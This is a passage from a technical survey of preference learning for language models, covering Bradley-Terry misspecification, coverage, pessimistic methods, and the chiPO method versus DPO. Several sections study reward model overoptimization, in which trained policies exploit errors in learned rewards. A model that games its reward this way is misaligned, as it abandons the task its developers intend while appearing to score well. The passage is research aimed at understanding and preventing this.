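The idea behind this is reasonable, because scores allow indirect inference. With them, 99 well-chosen pairs can link 100 responses, while without them a researcher might have to compare all 4,950. But the stated rate can't be right for all values of γ, because it implies that a deviation of 0.08 requires 1/64 as many comparisons as a deviation of 0.01. An adversary who controls 8% of the probability can always imitate one who controls 1%, so the worst case cannot become easier as γ grows. If we extrapolate from Guo's simulation with γ = 0.01, ranking 100 responses with γ = 0.08 would take about 240 comparisons, far fewer than with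 no deviation.

Guo also notes that the bound is for a worst-case adversary and pairs drawn uniformly at random, and that choosing the pairs more cleverly can bring the number back to the order of n log n. Guo says the simulations support quadratic growth but cannot confirm a jump at γ = 0.

Ordinary label noise does not resemble this adversary. An annotator who answers at random 8% of the time fits the formula with γ = 0.08 and q = 0.5 for every pair. Each win rate moves slightly towards 50%, the ranking stays the same, and when the pairs are close, about 18% more labels make up for the weaker signal. A consistent bias towards long answers is more harmful, but it is also unlike the adversary. If it adds a fixed amount to the score of each long answer, the choices still follow the Bradley-Terry model, but with the wrong scores. To match Guo's worst case, the errors would have to differ from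 pair to pair in a way that hides the true ranking.

The thesis also argues that misspecification hurts DPO more than RLHF, with a loss proportional to γ for DPO and γ² for RLHF if the reward model is large enough. In simulations with γ = 0.1, average reward fell from 0.94 to 0.82 for DPO and to 0.87 for RLHF with a medium-sized reward model. The explanation is incomplete because it assumes that the model class contains a nearly correct reward function but does not establish that training would find it. With unlimited data, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss would converge to the same distorted scores as DPO.

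### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* that developers don't need accurate choice probabilities, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order and can do so even when the formula is wrong.

Under strong stochastic transitivity, if response A usually beats B, A also beats every third response at least as often as B does, so A has the higher average win rate. Under the conditions of Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem (unlimited, evenly spread comparisons and unrestricted scores), the fitted scores follow the average win rate, so A also gets the higher score. This result covers Thurstone's model and the annotator who answers at random 8% of the time.

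Fitted scores can put options in a different order from the votes even when the votes satisfy weak transitivity. The pooled votes of the five people who ranked colours satisfy it, with blue ahead of red and red ahead of green, but the fitted scores put red first. The kind of failure that Chawla and colleagues found in AI labels can therefore change the order.

Uneven comparisons can also change the ranking of outcomes. Shi and colleagues drew most of their candidate outcomes from the model's own predictions, and in 107 of 153 situations the best Bradley-Terry fit did not rank outcomes by average win rate. Training preserved some of the order, as the model's most likely outcome matched the true one about 94% of the time, compared with 95% before. Choosing a new hazard threshold removed the loss of utility, but setting it required the true probabilities, which the comparisons were supposed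 to replace. The model also still chose worse pushes when it had several options.

Scores that put responses in the right order are enough for sampling several responses and keeping the best one, but not for training with a KL penalty, where the optimal policy also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. In the earlier three-response example, the best policy at β = 1 answered C 34% of the time. If the fitted scores are 0, 1 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the order is still right, but the resulting policy answers C 79% of the time. Measured by the true rewards minus the penalty, this policy scores 0.34, worse than the 0.5 from leaving the reference policy unchanged.

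### What robust estimators add

Ye and colleagues accept that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong and try to make better use of the labels. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), first fits a more flexible auxiliary model that predicts choices and need not use scores. It then trains the usual reward model or policy on a modified loss. This is the ordinary loss on each human label, minus the loss that the auxiliary model would expect on the same pair, plus the expected loss on new pairs sampled from the reference policy. The auxiliary model supplies the label probabilities for the new pairs.

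If the reference policy is known, the last two terms cancel on average, so they don't change the target, but they do reduce the influence of chance in individual labels. If the auxiliary model gives A a 70% chance of winning and the annotator picks A, the first two terms together equal 0.3 times the loss if A wins minus 0.3 times the loss if B wins. The label therefore contributes only what the auxiliary model didn't predict, and the new pairs supply the rest of the training signal.

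According to the theorem, this lowers the variance of the estimates when the assumed model is wrong and makes no difference when the model is right, in the limit of many labels. It does not reduce the regret that would remain with unlimited labels. A robust estimator of this kind therefore needs fewer labels to approach the same flawed estimate.

On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4o-mini chose VRPO's responses over DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from handling misspecification, because VRPO also beat DPO on film reviews whose labels the researchers had simulated from a Bradley-Terry model, where the theory predicts no difference. They suspect that DPO estimated the preferences poorly. The improvement was modest on summaries of Reddit posts. They say this is probably because their reference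 policy was not the one that produced the data.

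## Does a reward model that is accurate on its data produce a good policy?

A reward model can predict people's choices well on comparisons it has not seen and still produce a bad policy, even if people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. For a program that sorts photographs, accuracy on a fair sample is a good guide to accuracy in use, because the program has no influence on which photographs people take. A reward model does influence which responses it has to judge, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highly, including responses that the reward model overrates. Overrating a response that makes up a thousandth of the data hardly affects the measured accuracy, but the trained policy may give that response every time.

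### Low error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model's expected error on test data is low enough, the policy trained on it has low regret even in the worst case. But it also proves that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

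A prompt with three responses shows why both are true. The good response has a true reward of 1 and makes up 50% of the data, the fair one has 0.5 and makes up 49.9%, and the bad one has 0 and makes up 0.1%. A reward model scores the first two correctly but scores the bad response 1.1. Its average error is only 0.001 × 1.1, or 0.0011. But a policy that maximizes the score always produces the bad response, so its regret is 1, the largest possible. Testing would probably miss the problem, because a random sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no bad ones.

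For a reward model to rank the bad response above the good one, its errors on the two must add up to at least 1. Each response makes up at least 0.1% of the data, so any reward model with an average error below 0.001 ranks them correctly. More generally, if the policy picks the highest-scoring response, its regret is at most the average error divided by the probability of the rarest response. The guarantee therefore requires that every response can appear in the data and that the error is small compared with the probability of the rarest. If the bad response made up one millionth of the data, guaranteeing the correct ranking would require an average error below 0.000001, and most texts that a language model could write are far rarer than that.

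According to Fluri and colleagues, similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Suppose the reference policy has the same probabilities as the data, and the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.1. The best policy for the mistaken score of 1.1 now gives the bad response only 0.5% of the time. But a score of 1.84 raises this to 90%, while the average error rises only to 0.0018. A response with reference probability p needs a lead in score of roughly β ln(1/p) to become the policy's most likely response. This lead grows slowly as p falls, so its contribution to the average error still shrinks toward zero. In this example, capping the scores at 1 would lower the bad response's probability to about 0.2%.

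These theorems describe worst cases. A network may well score a rare bad response correctly because it resembles common bad ones, and the theorems do not estimate how often this happens. They show only that a low test error does not rule out the failure.

### Measuring coverage

Whether the error on the data carries over to the policy depends on how far the two differ. Theorists measure this with a coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues use

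C(π) = average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over responses y drawn from π,

where π₀ is the reference policy that produced the compared responses. For a policy that always gives the same response, this is one over that response's reference probability. The table applies it to the earlier example, in which the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The last row adds a different case, in which a policy gives a one-in-a-million response 10% of the time and otherwise follows the reference policy.

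| Policy | Coverage coefficient | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 0 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 1.8 | 0.30 |
| Always A (common) | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| Always C (less common) | 10 | 2.30 |
| One-in-a-million response, 10% of the time | About 10,000 | 1.06 |

The coefficient matters because the average error on the policy's own responses is at most

√(C(π) × average squared error on the reference policy's responses).

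If the average squared error is 0.01, the bound is 0.13 for the policy that always answers A and 0.32 for the one that always answers C. For the policy in the last row it is 10, which gives no information if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The table also shows a weakness of the KL penalty. The penalty for this last policy is less than half the penalty for always answering C, although the data contain far less information about what the last policy does.

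### Covering one policy or all of them

A method that needs the data to cover only one good policy can work with ordinary data. If C is the best response and appears a tenth of the time, the policy that always gives C has a coverage coefficient of 10, however many rare responses exist. Covering every policy is much harder. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defines this global coverage by the largest ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) that any policy reaches on any response. Some policy always gives the rarest response, so this ratio is at least the number of possible responses, which is about 10^470 for 100-token texts.

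Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose people split evenly between A and B, and the reference policy never produces C. DPO's loss depends only on how the policy's probabilities for A and B have changed relative to each other, so a policy that produces each half the time has the same loss as one that produces each 1% of the time and C the remaining 98%. The theorem holds even when the rewards implied by the policy are nearly correct for A and B, including the constant that comparisons can't determine. If both true rewards are 0, β is 1 and both implied rewards are −0.1, A and B together get 90.5% of the probability and C gets 9.5%. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite. A real language model gives every text some probability, so its divergence would be finite but could be very large.

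RLHF does better in this analysis because it measures the KL penalty on responses that the current policy writes. If no learned score exceeds R in absolute value, the trained policy's divergence is at most 2R/β, so the data need to cover only the policies within that distance. Bounded scores are a reasonable assumption because developers often clip or normalize rewards. The guarantee can still be weak, since with scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL-penalized policy can make a response up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was before training. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the error can grow exponentially in this way, and they conjecture that data covering only one good policy are not enough for RLHF.

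| Method | What the data must cover |
|---|---|
| Choosing the highest fitted score | Every candidate policy |
| DPO | Every policy |
| RLHF with a KL penalty and bounded scores | Every policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy |
| Pessimistic methods | One good policy |

Based on this analysis, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO. The penalty is measured on fresh responses from the current policy, and these need no labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44% to 50%. This was still below the win rate other researchers had reported for PPO.

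### How pessimism works

A pessimistic method needs less coverage because it discounts high scores that the data don't support. The pessimistic maximum likelihood method of Zhu and colleagues assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Like the online algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, it fits the weights and builds a confidence set around them. The size of this set depends on a number f.

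The method then gives each policy the lowest average reward that any weights in the set allow. This worst-case score has a simple formula:

estimated reward − f × u(π),

where u(π) is large if the policy's average features point in directions that the data barely explored. Finally, the method picks the policy with the highest worst-case score. Both parts of the formula measure features from a fixed starting point, because comparisons reveal only differences. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting from the features that appear most often in the data.

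The earlier example of an online algorithm illustrates the calculation. B appears in every comparison there, so it is the natural starting point.

| Response | Estimated score relative to B | Margin | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.99 | 0.40 | −1.39 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.80 | −0.39 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Plain maximum likelihood picks C, which won 15 of its 25 comparisons. The pessimistic method picks B, because C's lead could be luck. If C kept winning 60% of the time, its worst-case score would become positive after about 100 comparisons. The online algorithm instead uses the same margins to seek out uncertain responses, which makes sense only if more labels are available.

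The guarantee follows from the rule. With high probability, no policy is worse than its worst-case score, so the chosen policy is at least as good as the score that won. That score is at least as high as the best policy's, which falls short of the best policy's true value by at most two of its own margins. The margins of all the other policies drop out. Up to a constant, the bound is

regret ≤ √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) × u(π⋆),

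with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of comparisons and B limits the size of the weights. The small number λ keeps the formula usable when the data miss some directions entirely, and γ shrinks quickly as the range of possible rewards grows. The last factor, u(π⋆), is a coverage coefficient for the best policy alone. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the dependence on d, n and coverage by more than a constant factor.

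### Beyond known features

Zhu and colleagues say that their algorithm may be impossible to implement directly when the reward model is a neural network. They suggest that InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the original model plays a similar role, and they offer their theorem as a rationale for it. But Huang and colleagues think this KL penalty is too weak to provide pessimism, for the reason in the last row of the coverage table. Their own method, χPO, uses a stricter penalty.

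*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for known features. Its confidence set contains every reward function in a chosen class that fits the recorded choices nearly as well as the best one. If "nearly as well" means a log-likelihood within 2 of the maximum, then in the example C's 15 wins in 25 comparisons allow any lead over B between −0.40 and 1.26, almost the same range as the margin above gives. But in theory the rule works equally well for a neural network.

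The method chooses the policy whose worst-case advantage over a known reference distribution is largest. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret against a target policy is at most a constant times

C_r × κ × √(log(N/δ)/n),

where N measures the size of the reward class and κ is one over the smallest slope of the link function. The coefficient C_r compares two errors that a candidate reward function could make. One is its error about the target policy's average advantage over the reference distribution, and the other is its typical error on the compared pairs. The theorem assumes bounded reward, realizability and a known link function. If the target is the reference distribution itself, C_r is zero. The learned policy is therefore at least as good, with high probability, as the one that produced the data, provided the developers use that policy as the reference.

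Coverage has to hold for whole responses, because people judge whole responses. If a policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the reference policy does, it makes the full text about 13,800 times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step well is not enough in general, even if the true reward is the sum of a reward for each step.

The remaining obstacle is that finding the best policy against the least favourable reward function is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty in practice.

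### Overoptimization in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the problem in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses using this model's "gold" scores and fitted smaller reward models to the labels. They then optimized against the smaller models using PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

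The gold score rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. The gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) for PPO, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty weight). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gold score for best-of-n sampling would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples, and return to its starting value at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

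Random noise alone does not explain the fall. If the learned score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of each increase in score would come from the noise, but the true reward would never go down. A fall requires another kind of error, such as the overrated rare response in the three-response example. Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early. This supports the view that the penalty is a poor form of pessimism, though they warn the result may be sensitive to training settings.

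DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. When the penalty for moving away was weak, win rates often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. For DPO, the accuracy of the implied rewards on held-out comparisons had little or no correlation with the win rate, which is direct evidence against choosing a model by its accuracy on preference data.

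Overoptimization also affects rewards that do not come from comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score of a model trained on medical rubrics peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the training score climbed to 72%. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimization, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gains shrink with each round.

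A flawed reward model need not produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that overrates every response by the same amount, which can't change the response that best-of-n sampling picks. The effect of errors depends on which responses they affect. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that errors among the best responses made the win rate collapse as the KL divergence grew. When the reward model ranked the top 10% of responses correctly but misjudged the rest, the win rate came close to the optimum at moderate divergence. An average error over all the data can't distinguish these two cases.

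### What the theory predicts

Theory can explain the early rise and the slow returns to extra data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy can improve on the reference policy's average reward by more than

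σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K gives the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues observed. The part with M reflects the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. With p = 1, the limit set by the data is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

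This is consistent with the faster rate for pessimism, because Zhu and colleagues measure the shortfall relative to a fixed policy that the data cover, whereas here the number of better responses is practically unlimited.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues labelled up to 300,000 pairs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but tests on the two larger models favoured √(log M) when the labels contained no noise. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and they included no human labels.

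The theorem does not predict the decline. Its matching lower bound uses an ideal reward model, which gives each response its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Optimizing against such a model stops improving the policy once the data are exhausted, but does not make it worse. The decline in real systems therefore comes at least partly from how developers fit and use reward models, and a better method could in principle avoid it with the same data.

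## χPO: a proven method tried on a language model

Huang and colleagues designed χPO (χ²-preference optimization) to reduce DPO's overoptimization without new data. Earlier pessimistic methods were impractical for language models, but χPO changes only one line of DPO and runs on an ordinary language model. For its guarantee to hold, the data need to cover only one good policy.

### The changed line

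Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. In this notation, DPO's loss on a record where w beat l is −log σ(β log z(w) − β log z(l)). χPO replaces log z with

φ(z) = z + log z.

The new formula comes from a different penalty for departing from the reference policy π₀. Many such penalties equal β times the average of a function f(z) over responses drawn from π₀. At the best policy, shifting a little probability between two responses to a prompt doesn't change the objective, so r − βf′(z) must be the same for every response to that prompt. The reward is therefore βf′(z) plus a constant, which cancels when two responses are compared, as in DPO.

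| Penalty | f(z) | f′(z), without constants |
|---|---|---|
| KL | z log z | log z |
| χ² | ½(z − 1)² | z |
| χ² plus KL | ½(z − 1)² + z log z | z + log z |

The χ² penalty provides the statistical guarantee, but the derivation fails if it is used alone, because the best policy may then give some responses a probability of exactly zero. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, this happens to the worst response once β falls to 0.5. Adding the KL term keeps every probability positive, because its slope goes to minus infinity as z approaches zero. Giving the KL term a much smaller weight than the χ² term changes the guarantee by at most a small factor.

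### Why this penalty is pessimistic

The coverage coefficient C(π) equals one plus twice the χ² divergence, so the χ² penalty is large for exactly those policies whose scores are least reliable.

KL lacks this property, as the one-in-a-million policy in the earlier coverage table shows. That policy's χ² divergence is about 5,000, compared with 4.5 for the policy that always answers C.

The two penalties produce very different policies from the same flawed scores. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a response can become up to 22,000 times as likely as before under the KL penalty, but only about 9 times as likely under the combined penalty. In the earlier example of a rare bad response with a mistaken score of 1.84, that response has a probability of 90% under the KL penalty. The combined penalty reduces this to 0.9% and gives the good response 95%.

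Caution is a disadvantage when a rare response really is the best one. If the score of 1.84 were correct, β would have to fall to about 0.002 before the policy gave that response half the time.

### The theorem

The guarantee rests on five assumptions.

- People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R.
- Both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy.
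- The class of policies Π contains the best policy under the combined penalty.
- For every policy in the class, βφ(z) differs by at most V between any two responses to a prompt.
- Training finds the policy in the class with the lowest loss. (The loss in the theorem also clips the difference between the two βφ(z) terms to the range from −2R to 2R.)

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret against any comparison policy π⋆ is at most a constant times

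V e^(2R) √(C(π⋆)L/n) + βC(π⋆) + V² e^(4R) L/(βn),

where n is the number of comparisons and L = log(|Π|/δ). With the best β for a given π⋆, only the first term remains. The coverage of other policies does not appear. If nobody knows C(π⋆) when choosing β, a standard choice still gives a bound that shrinks like 1/√n, but with C(π⋆) in place of its square root. For a coverage coefficient of 10, that makes the bound about three times as large.

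In the proof, minimizing the χPO loss amounts to fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood. The reward model is the implicit reward of the learned policy π̂, r̂ = βφ(z). Standard results bound the typical error of r̂ on pairs from the reference policy by some ε that shrinks like 1/√n. By the earlier coverage bound, its average error on responses from another policy π is then at most about ε√C(π).

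The next step is a lemma showing that π̂ is the best policy for its own implicit reward under the combined penalty. So π̂ scores at least as well as π⋆ on that penalized objective, and its regret is at most the sum of three parts:

1. the error on π⋆, about ε√C(π⋆);
2. the penalty on π⋆, about βC(π⋆);
3. the error on π̂ minus the penalty on π̂, about ε√C(π̂) − βC(π̂)/2.

A method without pessimism can fail on the third part, because training may have moved π̂ anywhere. χPO's penalty grows faster than the error, so the error minus the penalty never exceeds ε²/(2β), wherever the policy ends up. With ε = β = 0.1 and a coverage coefficient of 10,000, the error bound is 10 and the penalty is 500. The one-in-a-million policy above has this coverage, but its KL penalty is only about 0.1, which offsets almost none of the error.

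Choosing β means balancing the second and third parts. A large β makes it harder for the policy to reach good responses, and a small one leaves more room for errors in the implicit reward.

### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt and four responses, A, B, C and D. With n = 10 comparisons, the reference policy produces A half the time, B and C 5% each, and D 40%. Two candidate reward functions both assign 0.5 to A and 0 to D. The true function assigns 1 to B and 0 to C, and the other swaps them.

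Ten comparisons involve 20 responses, so there is a 12% chance that neither B nor C appears. When that happens, the data fit both reward functions equally well, and the method may select the wrong one. No method can learn to choose B from such data, but a good one should still do nearly as well as always answering A, which the data cover well. The table gives the policies that result from the wrong reward function and their regret compared with always answering A.

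| β | DPO: A | DPO: C | DPO: regret | χPO: A | χPO: C | χPO: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 1% | over 99% | 0.50 | 55% | 45% | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 0.47 | 72% | 26% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 44% | 53% | 0.28 | 70% | 15% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 17% | 0.17 | 59% | 9% | 0.17 |

DPO multiplies C's small reference probability by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At that setting, it also lowers the probabilities of A and D, the two responses in the data. Several researchers have similarly observed the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses falling together in real DPO training. χPO raises A's probability from 50% to 72%.

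A larger β also brings DPO's regret close to χPO's in the table. With ten comparisons, DPO's regret is 0.16 at its best β, about 0.55, while χPO's lowest regret is 0.13. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's regret stays above a fixed level as n grows if β is at most 1/(2 ln n), but with one prompt, setting β to 1/ln n avoids this problem.

They therefore add a second prompt, on which the best response leads the others by only ln 2/(2 ln n), or 0.05 for n = 1,000. A β large enough to keep DPO away from C on the first prompt is too large for DPO to exploit the small lead on the second, so its regret can shrink no faster than 1/ln n, whatever the β. If the data again leave out B and C and the method picks the wrong reward function, the best β for 1,000 comparisons gives an average regret of about 0.025 for DPO and 0.007 for χPO. With a million comparisons, the figures are about 0.006 and less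 than 0.0001.

### Why a supervised loss is not enough

A simpler fix is to add a supervised loss to DPO that rewards the policy for keeping a high probability on responses typical of the reference policy. Three groups proposed versions of this in 2024, with proofs that the data needs to cover only one good policy. Huang and colleagues show that these proofs depend on an assumption that neural networks don't satisfy.

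Pessimistic methods pick a policy and then judge it by the least favourable reward function, which is impractical for a language model. Reversing the order, by picking the reward function first and then the best policy for it, gives DPO with a supervised loss. The two orders give the same answer if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Weighted sums of fixed features form a convex class, but neural networks generally do not.

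The four-response example has only two reward functions, so its set of reward functions is not convex. If the policy is chosen first, it has to do well under both functions, which favours A. If the reward function is chosen first, the two functions tie, and the method can again pick the wrong one and answer C. The supervised loss doesn't break the tie, because B and C have the same reference probability.

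If the class also contained the average of the two functions, under which A, B and C are all worth 0.5, that average would be the least favourable of the three functions. At β = 0.1 and n = 10, the best policy for it answers A 83% of the time and B and C about 8% each, with a regret of only 0.002.

Huang and colleagues prove that the supervised loss fails at every β and every weight on the loss when the second prompt is included. The result removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the loss is useless in practice. The proof uses a class of only two reward functions, whereas a neural network can represent many functions between them.

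### The test on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. They started from a one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model, that had already had supervised training on summaries. They trained it with each method on about 93,000 comparisons and had GPT-4o judge the resulting summaries of 512 posts against those in the dataset. The table gives the average win rate over three random seeds, with standard errors.

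| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The first row is a standard setup for DPO, and the difference between the two methods there is well within the noise. χPO does better than DPO when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker. In the most extreme setting, DPO loses almost every comparison, while χPO still wins about half. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table differ only by a factor of ten.

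This experiment gives someone who tunes DPO well little reason to switch to χPO. DPO's best result in the table is 0.7 points below χPO's. In a run over two passes, DPO's win rate peaked after about half a pass, so stopping then might have closed the gap. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports that DPO's win rate on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues also peaked, then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. Before the decline, it was higher than RLHF's at a comparable KL divergence.

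To find the peak, someone has to judge the model's responses during training. In the same experiment in *Ultra-DPO*, accuracy on held-out comparisons kept rising while the win rate fell, so a developer who monitored only preference data would have trained for too long. χPO is more attractive when judging responses is expensive or when a developer can afford only one run. χPO also involves tuning, since Huang and colleagues searched over two extra settings for it.

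Comparing the methods at equal β also makes DPO look more fragile than it is. χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's, and its policy stayed much closer to the reference policy at the same β, so a β of 0.005 restrains DPO much less than it restrains χPO. χPO also declined with more training, losing about eight points between two and four passes at β = 0.05.

### What ran and what the theorem covers

The ratio z can be enormous for long texts, which made training unstable. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues therefore used a more general formula,

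exp(clip(α log z)) + γ log z,

where the clipping keeps the exponent between −88 and 20. With α = γ = 1, this is χPO's formula apart from the clipping. With α = ¼, the first term becomes the fourth root of z, whose penalty lies between KL and χ² in strength. They tried α at ¼ and 1 and γ at 0.1 and 1.

Judging by the settings they list for each run, only one row of the table, two passes at β = 0.05, appears to have used α = 1. All the runs at β = 0.005, where the contrast with DPO is greatest, seem to have used the fourth root. In theory, with rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.1 and γ = 1, a response can become about 500 times as likely under the fourth root, compared with 9 times under χPO's original formula. Huang and colleagues say that their proof extends to these weaker penalties with a slower rate, but they don't write out the extended proof.

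The experiment departs from the theorem in other ways too.

| In the theorem | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| Clipping of the difference in implicit reward, based on the largest possible reward | Clipping of each exponent to avoid numerical errors; the largest reward is unknown |
| β set from the number of comparisons and, ideally, the coverage of a good policy | β fixed at 0.05 or 0.005 |
| The policy with the lowest loss | The policy after one, two or four passes of gradient training |
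| Responses from the reference policy | A dataset from 2020, three years older than Pythia |

The limit V on implicit rewards is a less obvious gap between theory and practice. Like DPO's loss, χPO's depends only on the responses in the data, so the loss alone wouldn't stop the policy from moving probability to a response that nobody compared. In the theorem, the limit prevents this by capping z at roughly V/β for every response under every policy in the class. Huang and colleagues argue that the cap is harmless in principle, since the best policy under the combined penalty already satisfies it. But they acknowledge that enforcing it may be impractical, because that would require checking all pairs of responses. Clipping the loss on the recorded pairs doesn't enforce the cap for every response.

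They also analyse a version that avoids the problem by fitting a separate reward model, whose scores are easy to cap, and then training the policy with a χ² penalty that can't exceed a fixed size. Its regret bound has no V but includes a term for imperfect optimization of the policy. Another variant, for preferences that no hidden score can explain, repeatedly trains the policy against its own earlier versions. Its guarantee requires that, for any policy it learns, the data cover a rival policy that does nearly as well against the learned policy as any other rival would. Their experiments test only χPO itself.

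### Later tests and extensions

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, repeated the comparison on the same kind of data with a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained small added matrices rather than all the weights, with β = 0.01. They also tested their own method, SquaredPO, which replaces KL's z log z with ½(log z)². The win rates are against the model before preference training, with GPT-4 as the judge.

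| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

The pattern matches the original experiment. After one pass, χPO brought no gain, and the two methods also nearly tied on two general benchmarks. Later, χPO did much less damage than the other method. No method improved the model by even two points, so the test is better evidence about avoiding damage than about learning preferences.

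SquaredPO's result makes it less certain that pessimism explains χPO's robustness. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 10% adds about 1.15 to the KL divergence but only 0.00007 to SquaredPO's penalty. SquaredPO is therefore the least pessimistic of the three methods about rare responses, yet its win rate held up best.

Pipano and colleagues designed SquaredPO to address a different problem, the falling probabilities of the compared responses. They prove that DPO's loss would be the same if its penalty applied only to those responses. If some other response scores at least as high, the best policy for that narrower problem gives each compared response at most 37% of its reference probability. The limit is 57% for χPO and 100% for SquaredPO, so for SquaredPO the argument no longer implies a decline. The three methods rank in the same order by win rate after two and four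 passes. Some of χPO's robustness may therefore come from its effect on the responses in the data rather than from its caution about other responses.

Other researchers have built on the theory. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to noisy labels and to labels randomized to protect annotators' privacy. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses a family of penalties that includes KL. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) moves a χ² term to the supervised stage before DPO. This change made both Mistral and Llama models weaker after the supervised stage but better after DPO.

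The most cautious report comes from Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. They study data in which each comparison comes with a rating gap, an estimate of how much better the preferred response is. Their main method, RDPO, uses the loss

−log σ(β log z(w) − β log z(l) − (β/β₁) × rating gap),

where a smaller β₁ places more trust in the ratings. With their usual settings, β = β₁ = 0.1, a pair with a gap of 1 starts with a loss of 1.31 instead of DPO's 0.69. Training therefore separates the two responses further when the ratings differ more. The regret bound depends on whichever is smaller, the error of the ratings or the error of learning from comparisons alone. With a well-chosen β₁, bad ratings therefore do not make the guarantee worse than DPO's.

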